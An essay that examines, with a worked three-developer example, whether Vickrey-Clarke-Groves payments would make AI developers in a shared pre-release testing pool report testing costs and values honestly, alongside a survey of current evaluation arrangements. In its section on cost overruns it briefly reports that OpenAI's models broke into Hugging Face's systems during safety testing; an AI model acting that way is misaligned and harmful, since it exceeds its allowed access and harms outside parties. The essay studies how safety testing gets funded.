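# Can Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments get AI developers to report testing costs and risks truthfully?

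## A shared testing pool and what its members would report

In pre-deployment testing, testers examine an AI model before its release. They look for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for dangerous conduct, such as deceiving the people who oversee the model. The large developers each spend money looking for many of the same hazards. They could instead form a testing pool, in which several developers share the work, cost and results of testing.

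To choose which tests to fund and which member should run them, a pool would need to know what each test would cost each member and what the results would be worth to each. Usually only the member itself has those figures, and if its bill depends on them, it has a reason to misreport them. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments set the bills so that, under certain conditions, no member can do better than by telling the truth. Economists developed them for auctions and public projects, and it is not obvious that AI developers meet the conditions. The cost of a new safety test is often a guess until somebody has run it, and one developer may know things about a hazard that would change what testing is worth to another.

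### Who tests models, and who pays

A developer usually tests its own model at its own expense, and outside testing is additional. OpenAI, for example, describes independent evaluations as a supplement to those it runs under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. It has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of the model's ability to hack and to plan laboratory experiments, among other things.

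Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Axios quotes Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, as saying that companies open their private models voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Some testers reported that they now get days to test instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model and soon hit its usage limits, so each one's use leaves less for the others even though they have not pooled their resources.

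METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have let it use their models for free by giving it access and tokens. This support is in kind, so METR has to find money for salaries elsewhere.

Since September 2026 there has also been a push for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with the same access as its senior staff. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on every frontier developer (one building the most advanced models) to host them. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators should accept no payment that depends on what they find, and their funding should be secure enough to continue after an unflattering report.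 The signatories also want evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs. A pool in which one member tests the models of the others would fail that last condition, so even a well-designed pool could only supplement independent evaluation.

Governments test models too. In the United States, a small division of the Commerce Department does this work. It is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It receives $10 million a year in taxpayer money, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, so companies can no longer learn through its publications what it finds in each other's models. An executive order that President Trump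 signed in June asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, as Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The newest layer is the external auditor. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Under the accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee all of this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. On December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that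 by December 31 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and that by January 31, 2027 they would have minimum internal standards in place. They will also "aim" to hold the board committee's review by the January date, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. All of this remains voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

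An auditor of this kind checks whether a company's controls work. This overlaps with building and running new tests on a new model, but it is a different job. Each company is to hire its own auditor, so the accord sets up no common fund. The signatories also promise to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices.

### The plan for a Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon form something closer to a pool. In September 2026, The Information first reported, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), that the three companies planned to start a standards body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. According to later reports cited by Stan (2026) in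 *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the Authority would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. Nobody had yet specified its enforcement powers.

It was also undecided whether the organization would run any tests itself. 李 (2026) gave a fuller account of the plan in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reporting that some members of the working group doubted the government center had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its work. The group had not settled how to divide the work with the center or what the membership rules would be. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be included in the first round of evaluations.

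The idea for a standards body goes back to a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which gives the only hint about funding. Hassabis proposed a body that would test the most powerful systems before release, and wrote that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because it would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quoted that passage and reported OpenAI's confirmation that the three companies were working on the idea. It also included an objection from the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, who called the leading American laboratories a "cartel" acting under the guise of safety.

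Developers pool some test results but much less of the cost of testing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic's stated reason, quoted by VentureBeat, was that no single team can explore every useful idea for a test. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise on the risks of AI agents inside their own companies, and each gave the evaluator access to its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the findings. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), which proposes a body to fund and accredit evaluators, the Federation of American Scientists complains that safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies picked. "Entirely" is too strong, given METR's unpaid work and the government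 center, but most of the money does come from the companies. Among the arrangements above, only the Standards Authority looks likely to collect developers' money for common use, and only if its founders follow Hassabis on funding.

The funding described so far consists of company budgets, a government allocation, free model use and industry contributions that nobody has yet designed. None of it is a VCG payment, so this section analyses a testing pool with VCG payments as a proposal. The accord and the Standards Authority are relevant mainly as evidence of what developers might be willing to join.

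### Three developers and one test programme

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, form a pool. A pool operator collects their reports, chooses the tests, and makes or collects payments. The pool is considering funding one test programme, a suite that checks whether a model can find and exploit unpublished software flaws. One member would run the tests on all three developers' models and share the results. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars.

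| Developer | Value of the programme to it | Cost if it runs the programme |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 13 |
| C | 1 | 15 |

The figures might differ because A is about to release a model with strong hacking skills and already owns most of the test equipment, while C sells a narrow product to which the hazard hardly applies. The figures are high but not absurd. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that information about a single unpublished flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, the flaws for a suite of fifty would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, not counting staff or computing.

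A developer's valuation is the most it would pay for a given outcome of the pool, before any transfer of money. A would pay up to 7 to have the programme run and see the results, and this figure does not include the cost of running it. A would not run the programme alone, since it would spend 9 to get something worth 7, and B and C have even less reason to, so nobody runs these tests without a pool.

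Together the three value the programme at 12. If A runs it, the group gains 12 − 9 = 3. If B runs it, the group loses 1; if C does, it loses 3; and if nobody does, it gains nothing. The efficient outcome is the one with the highest sum of the participants' valuations, net of cost, which here means A runs the programme. This sum includes only members of the pool, not people outside it who would suffer from a dangerous model.

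The usual assumption is that each developer has quasilinear utility, meaning that its payoff from the pool equals its valuation of the outcome plus the money it receives, minus the money it spends. If A runs the programme and the other two together send it 3.75, A's payoff is 7 − 9 + 3.75 = 1.75. Under this assumption, a dollar always counts the same, whether the company losing it is rich or on the edge of bankruptcy.

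The example also assumes private values, meaning that each developer's valuation depends only on its own information. A's valuation would still be 7 if A could read everything in C's files. This is often close enough to true for ordinary purchases, but it is much more doubtful for safety tests, because C's files might show that the hazard is worse than A believes. The example keeps the assumption for now so that it can address one difficulty at a time.

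The operator does not know any of the six figures in the table, so it has to ask the members for them and announce in advance the rule it will use to turn their reports into a decision and a set of payments. Such a rule is called a mechanism. Ideally, the mechanism makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy for every member, which means that the truth is at least as good for that member as any other report, whatever the others report. A developer can then report its real figures without having to guess what its rivals will say.

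### Sharing the bill in proportion to value

Here is a rule that many people would consider fair. The operator picks the member that reports the lowest cost and funds the programme if the reported values add up to at least that cost. That member gets its reported cost back from the pool. All three then split the bill in proportion to the values they reported. The pool breaks even by construction, and nobody pays more than the value it reported. (An equal split would charge C 3 for something worth 1 to it.)

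The rule works well when members report truthfully. A runs the programme, the bill is 9, and A, B and C pay 5.25, 3 and 0.75, which leaves each of them better off.

Now suppose B reports a value of 2 instead of 4. The reported values add up to 10, which still covers the cost of 9, so the programme goes ahead and B still sees the results. But B's share of the cost falls from 4/12 to 2/10, so its payment drops from 3 to 1.8, and A and C make up the difference. If B reported a value of 1, the total would be exactly 9, the programme would still go ahead, and B would pay 1.

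A can also gain by overstating its cost. Suppose it reports 11 for work that costs it 9. It is still the cheapest, since B reports 13, and the reported values of 12 still cover the bill, so the pool pays A 11. A's own share of the bill rises from 5.25 to about 6.42, but the other two members pay 5/12 of every dollar it adds. By overstating its cost by 2, A gains 2 × 5/12, or about 0.83.

The payoffs, rounded to two decimals, come out like this:

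| Reports | A | B | C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All truthful | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 3 |
| B reports a value of 2 | 0.70 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 3 |
| A reports a cost of 11 | 2.58 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Both of these at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row but the last, the right tests get done and the members disagree only about who pays. In the last row, the reported values total 10 and the reported cost is 11, so the operator rejects the programme and the gain of 3 is lost. Yet A and B would each have profited from misreporting if the other had been truthful.

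If all three members knew one another's figures, they might well avoid this by shading their reports only as far as the programme would still pass. But then the operator would hardly need to ask for reports. When they don't know, each has to guess how far it can shade, and its best report depends on what the others report. B's best report is 1 if A and C are truthful, 2 if C reports a value of zero, and 3 if C is truthful but A asks for 11. So B has no dominant strategy under this rule, truthful or otherwise.

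Patching the rule doesn't help much either. An audit of A's invoices might catch the padding after the work is done, but there is no invoice for what the results were worth to B. Fixing the shares in advance, say at a third each, removes B's reason to understate its value but gives others a reason to exaggerate theirs. A programme worth 7 to A and nothing to anyone else should not go ahead at a cost of 9, but A would report a value of 9 to get it because it would pay only 3.

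Under proportional sharing, B's report changes B's own bill even when it doesn't change the pool's decision, and the same goes for A's reported cost. With VCG payments, a member's report can change what that member pays or receives only by changing the pool's decision.

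## How VCG payments make truthful reports a dominant strategy

Three economists, working on different problems, found ways to separate what people report from what they pay. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, began with a market that has so few buyers and sellers that each must consider their own effect on the price. He imagined a state agency that handles all trade in a commodity. To find the right quantity, the agency needs to know every seller's costs and every buyer's values, but both sides have reason to misreport them, just as A and B did under proportional sharing.

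Vickrey's agency pays a seller, for each unit, the price that would have cleared the market if that seller had stopped at that unit. A seller who understates its costs has to deliver extra units that cost it more than they bring in, and one who overstates them loses more in payments than it saves by supplying fewer units. The agency would pay sellers more than it collected from buyers, and Vickrey found it "highly doubtful" that carrying out the scheme in full could be justified.

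The same article contains a much simpler mechanism, the second-price auction. Bidders submit sealed bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder that values the item at 10 and faces a rival bid of 8 pays 8 whether it bids 9, 10 or 50. If it bids 7, it loses an item it could have won at a profit of 2. If the rival bids 12 instead, a bid of 13 wins the item at a loss of 2.

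Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, reached a related rule for goods that everybody uses at once, as the members of a testing pool would use shared results. Society assigns each person a share of the cost before anyone reports. Anyone whose report changes the outcome also pays the net loss this causes everybody else. Suppose the cost of 9 in the example were common knowledge and each developer's share were 3. Net of that share, the programme is worth 4 to A, 1 to B and −2 to C. B and C together would reject it by a margin of 1, so A's report changes the decision and A pays 1 on top of its 3. The pool collects 10 for a programme that costs 9. Payments under Clarke's rule always cover the cost, but C loses 2 by taking part, so the system works only if C cannot opt out.

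In the third setting, the head of a conglomerate has to coordinate units whose managers know things about their own units that the head does not. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) gives each manager the unit's own profit, plus the profit the head expects the other units to make given everyone's messages, minus a constant. A manager therefore earns the most when the whole firm does. Groves proved that sending honest messages is each manager's best reply when the other managers are honest. Dominance is a stronger property because honesty must remain the best reply even when the others are dishonest. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits Groves and Loeb with proving dominance in 1975, and Clarke with proving it earlier for cases where one number describes each person's preferences.

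### The rule and the proof

Each developer in the pool would use the results and could also be chosen to run the testing programme, so it reports both what the programme is worth to it and what running it would cost. These two figures determine how it values every outcome the operator could choose. A values the outcome in which B or C runs the programme at 7. It values running the programme itself at 7 − 9 = −2, because each developer pays its own testing costs.

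Write x for an outcome, vᵢ(x) for member i's true valuation of it, and rᵢ(x) for the valuation that follows from i's report. The operator chooses the outcome d with the largest sum of reported valuations:

d = arg maxₓ Σᵢ rᵢ(x)

Here Σᵢ means "add up over all members", and arg maxₓ means "the x that makes this sum largest". If several outcomes tie, the operator can choose among them by any rule it fixed in advance.

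The payment needs two more symbols. Let Oᵢ(x) be the sum of the *other* members' reported valuations of outcome x. Let Nᵢ be the largest sum the others could reach, by their own reports, in a pool without i. The VCG payment to member i is then

tᵢ = Oᵢ(d) − Nᵢ

The operator pays i if tᵢ is positive, and i pays the operator if tᵢ is negative. The principle, as stated in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, is to charge each individual what its choice costs all the others, or to pay it what they gain.

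The proof that truth is a dominant strategy is short, and Kesselheim (2020), in *VCG Mechanisms*, gives essentially the same one. Member i's payoff is its true valuation of the chosen outcome plus the payment:

payoff of i = vᵢ(d) + Oᵢ(d) − Nᵢ

Nᵢ does not depend on i's report, because it comes from the others' reports in a pool without i. The middle term also adds up only the others' reports, but it depends on which outcome the operator picks, and i's report can influence that choice. So i's report affects i's payoff only through d, and i wants the operator to pick the outcome x with the largest vᵢ(x) + Oᵢ(x).

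The operator in fact picks the outcome with the largest rᵢ(x) + Oᵢ(x). If i reports truthfully, rᵢ is the same as vᵢ, so the operator does exactly what i would want. Suppose that a false report would lead the operator to some other outcome, d′. Since d was the best outcome for the sum that i cares about,

vᵢ(d) + Oᵢ(d) ≥ vᵢ(d′) + Oᵢ(d′)

Subtracting Nᵢ from both sides shows that telling the truth leaves the member at least as well off as lying. The proof doesn't require the others' reports to be true, so it holds whatever they report. If every member reports truthfully, the operator maximises the sum of true valuations, so d is the efficient choice.

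Nᵢ needs a more careful definition in a testing pool than in an auction. Kesselheim's version of the formula lets the others pick their best outcome from the full list. This is harmless when the members are bidding for an item, but here the list would include "A runs the programme", which would give B and C tests worth 5 to them with no charge for A's work. A's payment would be 5 − 5 = 0 and its payoff −2. Truth would still be A's best report, but A would be better off outside the pool. Nᵢ therefore has to leave out every outcome in which i runs the tests. With that correction, a truthful member's payoff equals the best total the pool can reach with it minus the best total without it, going by the others' reports. This is never negative in the example, because the pool could always choose the same outcome as it would without the member.

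All the proof requires of Nᵢ is that i's report cannot affect it. Any other sum with that property would also work, and every rule of this form is a Groves mechanism. The simplest version sets the sum to zero, so each member receives the others' reported value. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, analysed that version for a single yes-or-no project and suggested treating the cost as the report of an artificial extra player who values the project at minus its cost. A testing pool doesn't need an artificial player, because the tester is a real player with a cost to report.

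The outcome x can also be a whole plan covering many test programmes. Ausubel and Milgrom point out in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that the theory still holds if the party running the mechanism restricts the list of outcomes. A pool could, for instance, rule in advance that no developer tests its own models. The choice would then be efficient only among the remaining plans. In the example, where one member tests everybody's models, the only remaining plan would be to do nothing.

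The operator must find the exact best plan. With twenty candidate programmes, each of which it may drop or assign to one of three members, there are 4²⁰ plans, or about 1.1 trillion. If the programmes don't overlap, the operator can decide them one at a time. If they do, it may want to use a shortcut that finds a fairly good plan, but Kesselheim shows that for one natural shortcut in matching items to bidders, no payment rule makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. A pool with a few dozen programmes can probably still compute the exact answer.

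### The example solved

These are the three developers' valuations of the four possible outcomes, in millions of dollars:

| Outcome | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A runs it | −2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B runs it | 7 | −9 | 1 | −1 |
| C runs it | 7 | 4 | −14 | −3 |

If everyone reports truthfully, the operator picks the second row. It then calculates each member's payment by comparing how the others fare with and without that member.

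Without A, B and C value the programme at 5 but would have to spend at least 13 on it, so they would do nothing and get 0. With A, they get 5, so A receives 5. Without B, A and C value the programme at 8, which is less than A's cost of 9, so they would also do nothing and get 0. With B, they get −2 + 1 = −1 before payments, so B pays 1. Without C, A and B would still go ahead and gain 11 − 9 = 2, the same as they get with C, so C pays nothing.

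| Developer | Others' total with it | Others' total without it | Payment | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | receives 5 | 7 − 9 + 5 = 3 |
| B | −1 | 0 | pays 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A spends 9 on the tests and receives 5, so it bears a net cost of 4 for results worth 7 to it. The operator pays out 5 and collects 1, leaving a deficit of 4 that someone must cover.

Under proportional sharing, A gained about 0.83 by reporting a cost of 11. Under VCG payments, the same report gains A nothing. The programme still goes ahead, since 12 is more than 11, and A still receives 5, because that payment depends on B's and C's reports. If A reports 12.5, the operator cancels the programme and A loses its payoff of 3.

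B does no better by lying. If it reports a value of 2.5, the programme goes ahead and B still pays 1. If it reports 0, the total value falls to 8, the operator cancels the programme, and B loses its value of 3.

Suppose C tries to win the testing job by reporting a cost of 8 when the work would really cost it 15. The operator then prefers C to A. The other two get 11 with C and would get 2 without it, so C receives 9. Its payoff is 1 − 15 + 9 = −5, compared with 1 for telling the truth.

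| Lie | What the operator does | Liar's payment | Liar's payoff | Payoff from truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reports a cost of 11 | A runs the programme | receives 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A reports a cost of 12.5 | Cancels | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B reports a value of 2.5 | A runs the programme | pays 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B reports a value of 0 | Cancels | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C reports a cost of 8 | C runs the programme | receives 9 | −5 | 1 |

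Some of these lies do not reduce the liar's payoff, which dominance allows. But A could know that reporting 11 was harmless only if it knew what the others would report. Suppose B reports 2, as in the worst case under proportional sharing. If A reports 11, the operator cancels the programme and A gets nothing. If A reports its true cost of 9, the programme goes ahead and A receives 3, for a payoff of 1. Similarly, if A reports 11, B gets a payoff of 1 by reporting its true figure of 4 and paying 3, but gets nothing by reporting 2.

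C has less incentive to report accurately. If it reports any value from zero upward, the decision is the same and C pays nothing, so it has no reason to lie but also hardly any reason to work out the value carefully. Green and Laffont noted that this is usual in large groups. A report matters to the person making it only if it changes the decision, which becomes less likely as the group grows.

A lie that does the liar no harm can still cost another member money. When A reports 11, B's bill rises from 1 to 3, because the operator now believes that B's presence makes A do more expensive work. When B reports 2.5, A receives 3.5 instead of 5. The payments remove each member's incentive to lie on its own, but they don't protect it from the effects of other members' lies, which leaves room for two members to misreport together.

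### Why there is essentially no other payment rule

The pool may be able to pay A less than 5 and still keep truth-telling and the efficient choice, depending on what the operator already knows about A's possible costs.

With B's and C's reports fixed at their true values and A's value fixed at 7, the programme is worth funding if A's cost is below 12, but not if it is above 12. Suppose A receives a payment p when it runs the programme and nothing when the operator cancels it. The payment must be the same for every reported cost that leads to funding, or A would report whichever cost brought the highest payment. If A's true cost is 11.99, A must not lose by running the programme, so 7 − 11.99 + p must be at least 0, which means p must be at least 4.99. If its true cost is 12.01, A must not gain by reporting a lower cost to get the programme funded, so p can be at most 5.01. Repeating the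 argument with true costs closer to 12 narrows the range to p = 5, which is the VCG payment.

The argument works only if A's cost could be any value near 12. If everyone knew the cost was either 9 or 12.5, the two conditions would require only that p lie between 2 and 5.5. The operator could then pay A 2 instead of 5, and A would still do best by reporting truthfully.

After studying the yes-or-no project, Laffont and Green (1977) proved in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* that, in the general case, the Groves mechanisms are the only ones with dominant strategies and Pareto-optimal results (results that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off). Their theorem needs a very wide domain, meaning the set of valuations that members might have. As Holmström describes it, the domain has to contain every possible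 valuation, or at least every continuous one. A pool operator could object that some of these valuations are unrealistic, since no developer values a test suite at a trillion dollars, and that ruling them out might allow a better payment rule.

Holmström showed that it usually would not. His theorem requires only that the domain be smoothly connected, meaning that any two valuations a member might have are joined by a path of other possible valuations along which the figures change gradually, with no jumps or kinks, and at a bounded rate. Every convex domain qualifies, because it contains all the weighted averages of its valuations. The proof builds on the idea that a very small lie hardly changes the total value of the outcome, because the truth already maximizes that total. If the extra sum in a member's payment rose even slightly with its report, some small lie would be profitable. That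 sum therefore cannot depend on the member's report, which makes the rule a Groves mechanism.

A testing pool would normally meet this condition. If a developer's value could be anything from 0 to 20 and its cost anything from 0 to 30, the resulting valuations form a convex set. The condition fails if costs can take only a few separate values, such as 9 or 12.5. Holmström also constructed an example in which a single kink for each decision is enough to allow another payment rule. But the operator can't make another rule possible by offering only two options on the reporting form, because the underlying costs would still vary continuously. Developers with different costs would choose the same option, so the operator could no longer be sure of choosing efficiently.

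The rule can still vary only in the sum that the member's own report cannot affect. Ausubel and Milgrom show that in an auction even this sum is fixed if losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything and the possible valuations include having no interest in any item. The natural counterpart in the pool is that a developer should neither pay nor receive anything if it puts no value on the tests and its costs are too high for it ever to run them. If such a developer is possible, this requirement means that the sum has to be Nᵢ and VCG is the only possible rule.

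Holmström called the result negative because Groves payments need not add up to zero. A pool whose members dislike the payments in the example can't find a better formula that keeps both properties. It has to give up the efficient choice in some cases, accept a weaker guarantee than a dominant strategy, or narrow the range of possible costs.

### Second-price auctions and Shapley shares

For a single item, VCG is a second-price auction. The winner's presence deprives the second-highest bidder of the item, so the winner pays that bidder's value. The pool could auction the testing job this way, giving it to the developer with the lowest cost and paying the second-lowest cost. A would then get 13, more than the 12 that the three members together think the programme is worth. Because the auction collects no information about values, the pool can't use it to decide whether anybody should run the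 tests.

Truthful bidding also stops being a dominant strategy if the members share the bill. In an ordinary auction, the second-placed bidder sets the price but doesn't pay it. If B had to pay a third of A's fee, it could cut its share from 4.33 to 3.33 by bidding 10 instead of 13, as long as A still underbid it.

The two rules give the same payment when the tests would happen even without A. Suppose B valued the programme at 14. B and C would go ahead without A, with B as the tester, for a gain of 15 − 13 = 2. With A taking part, they gain 15, so A's VCG payment is 15 − 2 = 13, which is the second-lowest cost.

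Shapley-value cost sharing uses a similar idea about contributions. Suppose the developers join the pool one at a time, and each is credited with what it adds to the total gain when it joins. A developer's Shapley value is the average of its credits over every possible joining order. A and B can gain 2 together and the full group gains 3, while no other combination gains anything. Averaging over the six orders gives A 1.33, B 1.33 and C 0.33. These sum to 3, so the pool breaks even, and A, B and C bear about 5.67, 2.67 and 0.67 of the cost of 9.

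Each member's VCG payoff is what it adds if it arrives last, which is 3 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. These payoffs add up to more than the pool gains, because every member is credited with arriving last when only one could. Shapley shares avoid this problem, but members can gain by misreporting because a member's own report affects its share. If B reports a value of 2, each member's calculated gain becomes 0.33, B's bill falls from 2.67 to 1.67, and B is better off by 1.

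The Shapley method can also divide the cost without considering the values. Since the programme costs 9 however many developers use the results, each would pay 3. *The Need for Information*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Chicago, shows how equal shares can block a worthwhile project. In its example, two people consider a project that costs $100,000 and is worth $70,000 to one and $45,000 to the other. If each paid $50,000, the second person would lose $5,000, so they report a value of zero and block the project, even though it is worth $15,000 more than it costs. Under VCG payments, the first pays $55,000 and the second $30,000. Both report truthfully and the project goes ahead, but their payments fall $15,000 short of its cost.

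### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is correct, but it applies to a real testing pool only if several premises hold there:

- Each developer knows its own testing costs and what the results are worth to it. The proof compares reporting vᵢ with reporting something else, and a developer that has never run a test of this kind may not know its vᵢ.
- Values are private, as the example assumes. The proof gives each member a fixed vᵢ, which nothing the others know can change.
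- Utility is quasilinear, so the proof can simply add the payment to the valuation. Sinn (1986), in *Sufficient Conditions for a Vanishing Clarke Tax*, objected that such a charge bears no relation to what the payer can afford and may bankrupt it.
- Someone covers any imbalance between what the operator pays out and what it collects, and the developers choose to join.
- Each developer acts alone and only once. The proof changes one report at a time, with no side deals and no later round in which a rival could use what it has learned.
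- The developers see that truth is their best report. A dominant strategy is a fact about payoffs, and a finance department that distrusts the formula may pad its figures anyway.

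## Testing costs that are estimated rather than known

So far we have assumed that A knows the testing cost of 9 that it reports. Suppose instead that A knows only that the cost is equally likely to be 7 or 11, depending on how much computing the tests need. If A is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average payoff, it should report the average cost of 9, and the VCG result still holds.

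B and C value the programme at 5 between them, so A receives 5 for running it. A's payoff is 5 if the work costs 7 and 1 if it costs 11, an average of 3. Reporting 11 would not change this, because the operator funds the programme at any reported cost below 12. But if B and C had reported values totalling only 3, a report of 11 would have cancelled the programme, even though A could expect to gain 1 from it (its own value of 7, minus the average cost of 9, plus the payment of 3). If their values had totalled 1, a report of 7 would have got the programme funded at an average loss to A of 1. If A reports 9, its average cost, the programme is funded only when A can expect to gain from it, whatever B and C report.

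This requires A to be indifferent to how widely its cost could vary. If the cost were equally likely to be 1 or 17, A would end up with either 11 or −5, and a small company might add a safety margin to its report. The right margin could depend on how much A expects to be paid, and therefore on what the others report. A must also be unable to learn anything about its own cost from B's estimate, or the values are no longer private.

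### Who pays when the work runs over

The operator fixes VCG payments before the work starts, so the tester pays for any overrun. This discourages testers from underreporting their costs to win the job. When C won the job by reporting a cost of 8 instead of 15, it lost 5. If the pool had promised to cover overruns, C would have received another 7 and ended up with 2, more than the 1 it gets by telling the truth.

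The timing of the operator's payment also matters. Suppose A spends 6 and then discovers that finishing will cost another 8. A can't recover the first 6, and the finished results are worth 12 to the group, so A should finish. If A has already received its payment of 5 and can keep it, A will stop, because the results are worth only 7 to A. If the operator pays on delivery, A gets both the results and the payment by finishing, worth 12 in total, so it will spend the other 8.

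Overruns seem likely for the tests that developers would most want to share. In July 2026 Axios reported that accurate benchmarks of models' hacking skills were becoming too expensive to build, because bigger tests use more computing. Anyone buying unpublished software flaws for such a test also faces an unstable price. Under Chris Canal's price range, the total for fifty flaws could vary by $2.5 million, and Canal expected to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, so two companies might estimate very different costs for nominally the same job.

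Testing can also cause expensive accidents. That same month, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing. A developer's reported cost should include the expected cost of such accidents, which is much harder to estimate than the price of computing. There are few public figures on evaluation costs, so the operator would have little to compare the reports with.

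### Paying for a better estimate

A better estimate costs money and isn't always worth getting. The programme should go ahead whether A's cost is 7 or 11, so A doesn't need to find out which it is.

Now suppose the cost is equally likely to be 4 or 14. The average is still 9, so without further study the programme goes ahead and the group gains 3 on average. If A studies the job first, the programme goes ahead only if the cost turns out to be 4, for a gain of 8. If the cost turns out to be 14, the operator cancels the programme and the gain is zero. The average gain is then 4, so the study is worth 1 to the group. It is also worth 1 to A, whose average payoff rises from 3 to 4. A will therefore pay for the study whenever it costs less than 1, which is also when the study benefits the group.

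Other payment rules can discourage worthwhile studies. Under proportional sharing, even with truthful reports, the same study would be worth only about 0.58 to A, because the other members would get 5/12 of any saving, so A would skip the study if it cost 0.75.

Bergemann and Välimäki (2002), in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design*, proved the general result that, with private values, VCG payments give members the right incentive to gather information beforehand and still lead to the efficient choice afterwards. Bergemann, Shi and Välimäki (2008), in *Information Acquisition in Interdependent Value Auctions*, explain that this is because each member's payoff equals the group's total, apart from an amount the member cannot affect. The result fails in general when one member's information bears on another's valuation.

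Larson and Sandholm, in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, seem at first to have proved the opposite. They too assume quasilinear utility, private values and members that must work to learn their own values, but they also let members investigate one another. They ask for a mechanism with these properties:

- The operator doesn't do the members' estimating for them.
- No member has a reason to investigate another's values.
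- No member sends a report that rules out its own true value.
- Every member can affect the outcome.

They proved that no mechanism that asks only for valuations has all four properties in every case. The second property is the problem here. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be 8 or 18, and B can find out which through a study that costs 0.3. If A's cost is 9, the study is worth 0.5 to B, since B may turn out to be the cheaper tester. If A's cost is 7, the study is worth nothing. If B thinks 7 and 9 are equally likely, the study is worth only 0.25 on average, so B skips it. But if B could learn A's cost for 0.02, perhaps from a supplier they share, B would do that first and study its own cost only if A's was 9. This would raise B's average payoff by 0.08.

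The two results are compatible. In Bergemann and Välimäki's result, members gather the right amount of information given what the others plan to do, and B's snooping in this example helps the group. The group would do better still if the operator published A's cost before B decided, which would save the 0.02. Larson and Sandholm suggest that mechanisms with several stages might reduce the problem in this way, although publishing costs among competitors also has dangers.

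Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *Dominant-Strategy Auction Design for Agents with Uncertain, Private Values*, considered bidders who can study only their own values. They found that in some settings, the only single-item auctions with dominant strategies amount to a series of take-it-or-leave-it offers made to one bidder at a time. A pool could copy this by offering A a price for the job, letting A decide whether to study its costs before answering, and turning to B only if A refuses. But the operator would have to set the price without knowing the costs, so it would sometimes pick the wrong tester or none.

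Ozbek (2025), in *Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning*, keeps VCG and accepts a weaker guarantee. Each bidder first registers a plan for learning about its own value and pays a fee, then bids in a VCG auction. If one bidder changes its plan, its expected payoff changes by as much as the expected total for everyone. The set of plans that maximizes this total is therefore an equilibrium, in which no bidder gains by changing its plan alone. Ozbek's model has a single item, independent private values and risk-neutral bidders, but this argument uses only the form of the VCG payoff, so it should carry over to a pool with private values.

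There may also be worse equilibria, such as one where B pays for a study that A could have done for less, because both expect B to do it. Once members of a VCG pool have their estimates, reporting them is still a dominant strategy, but members have no dominant strategy for deciding how much to spend on the estimates.

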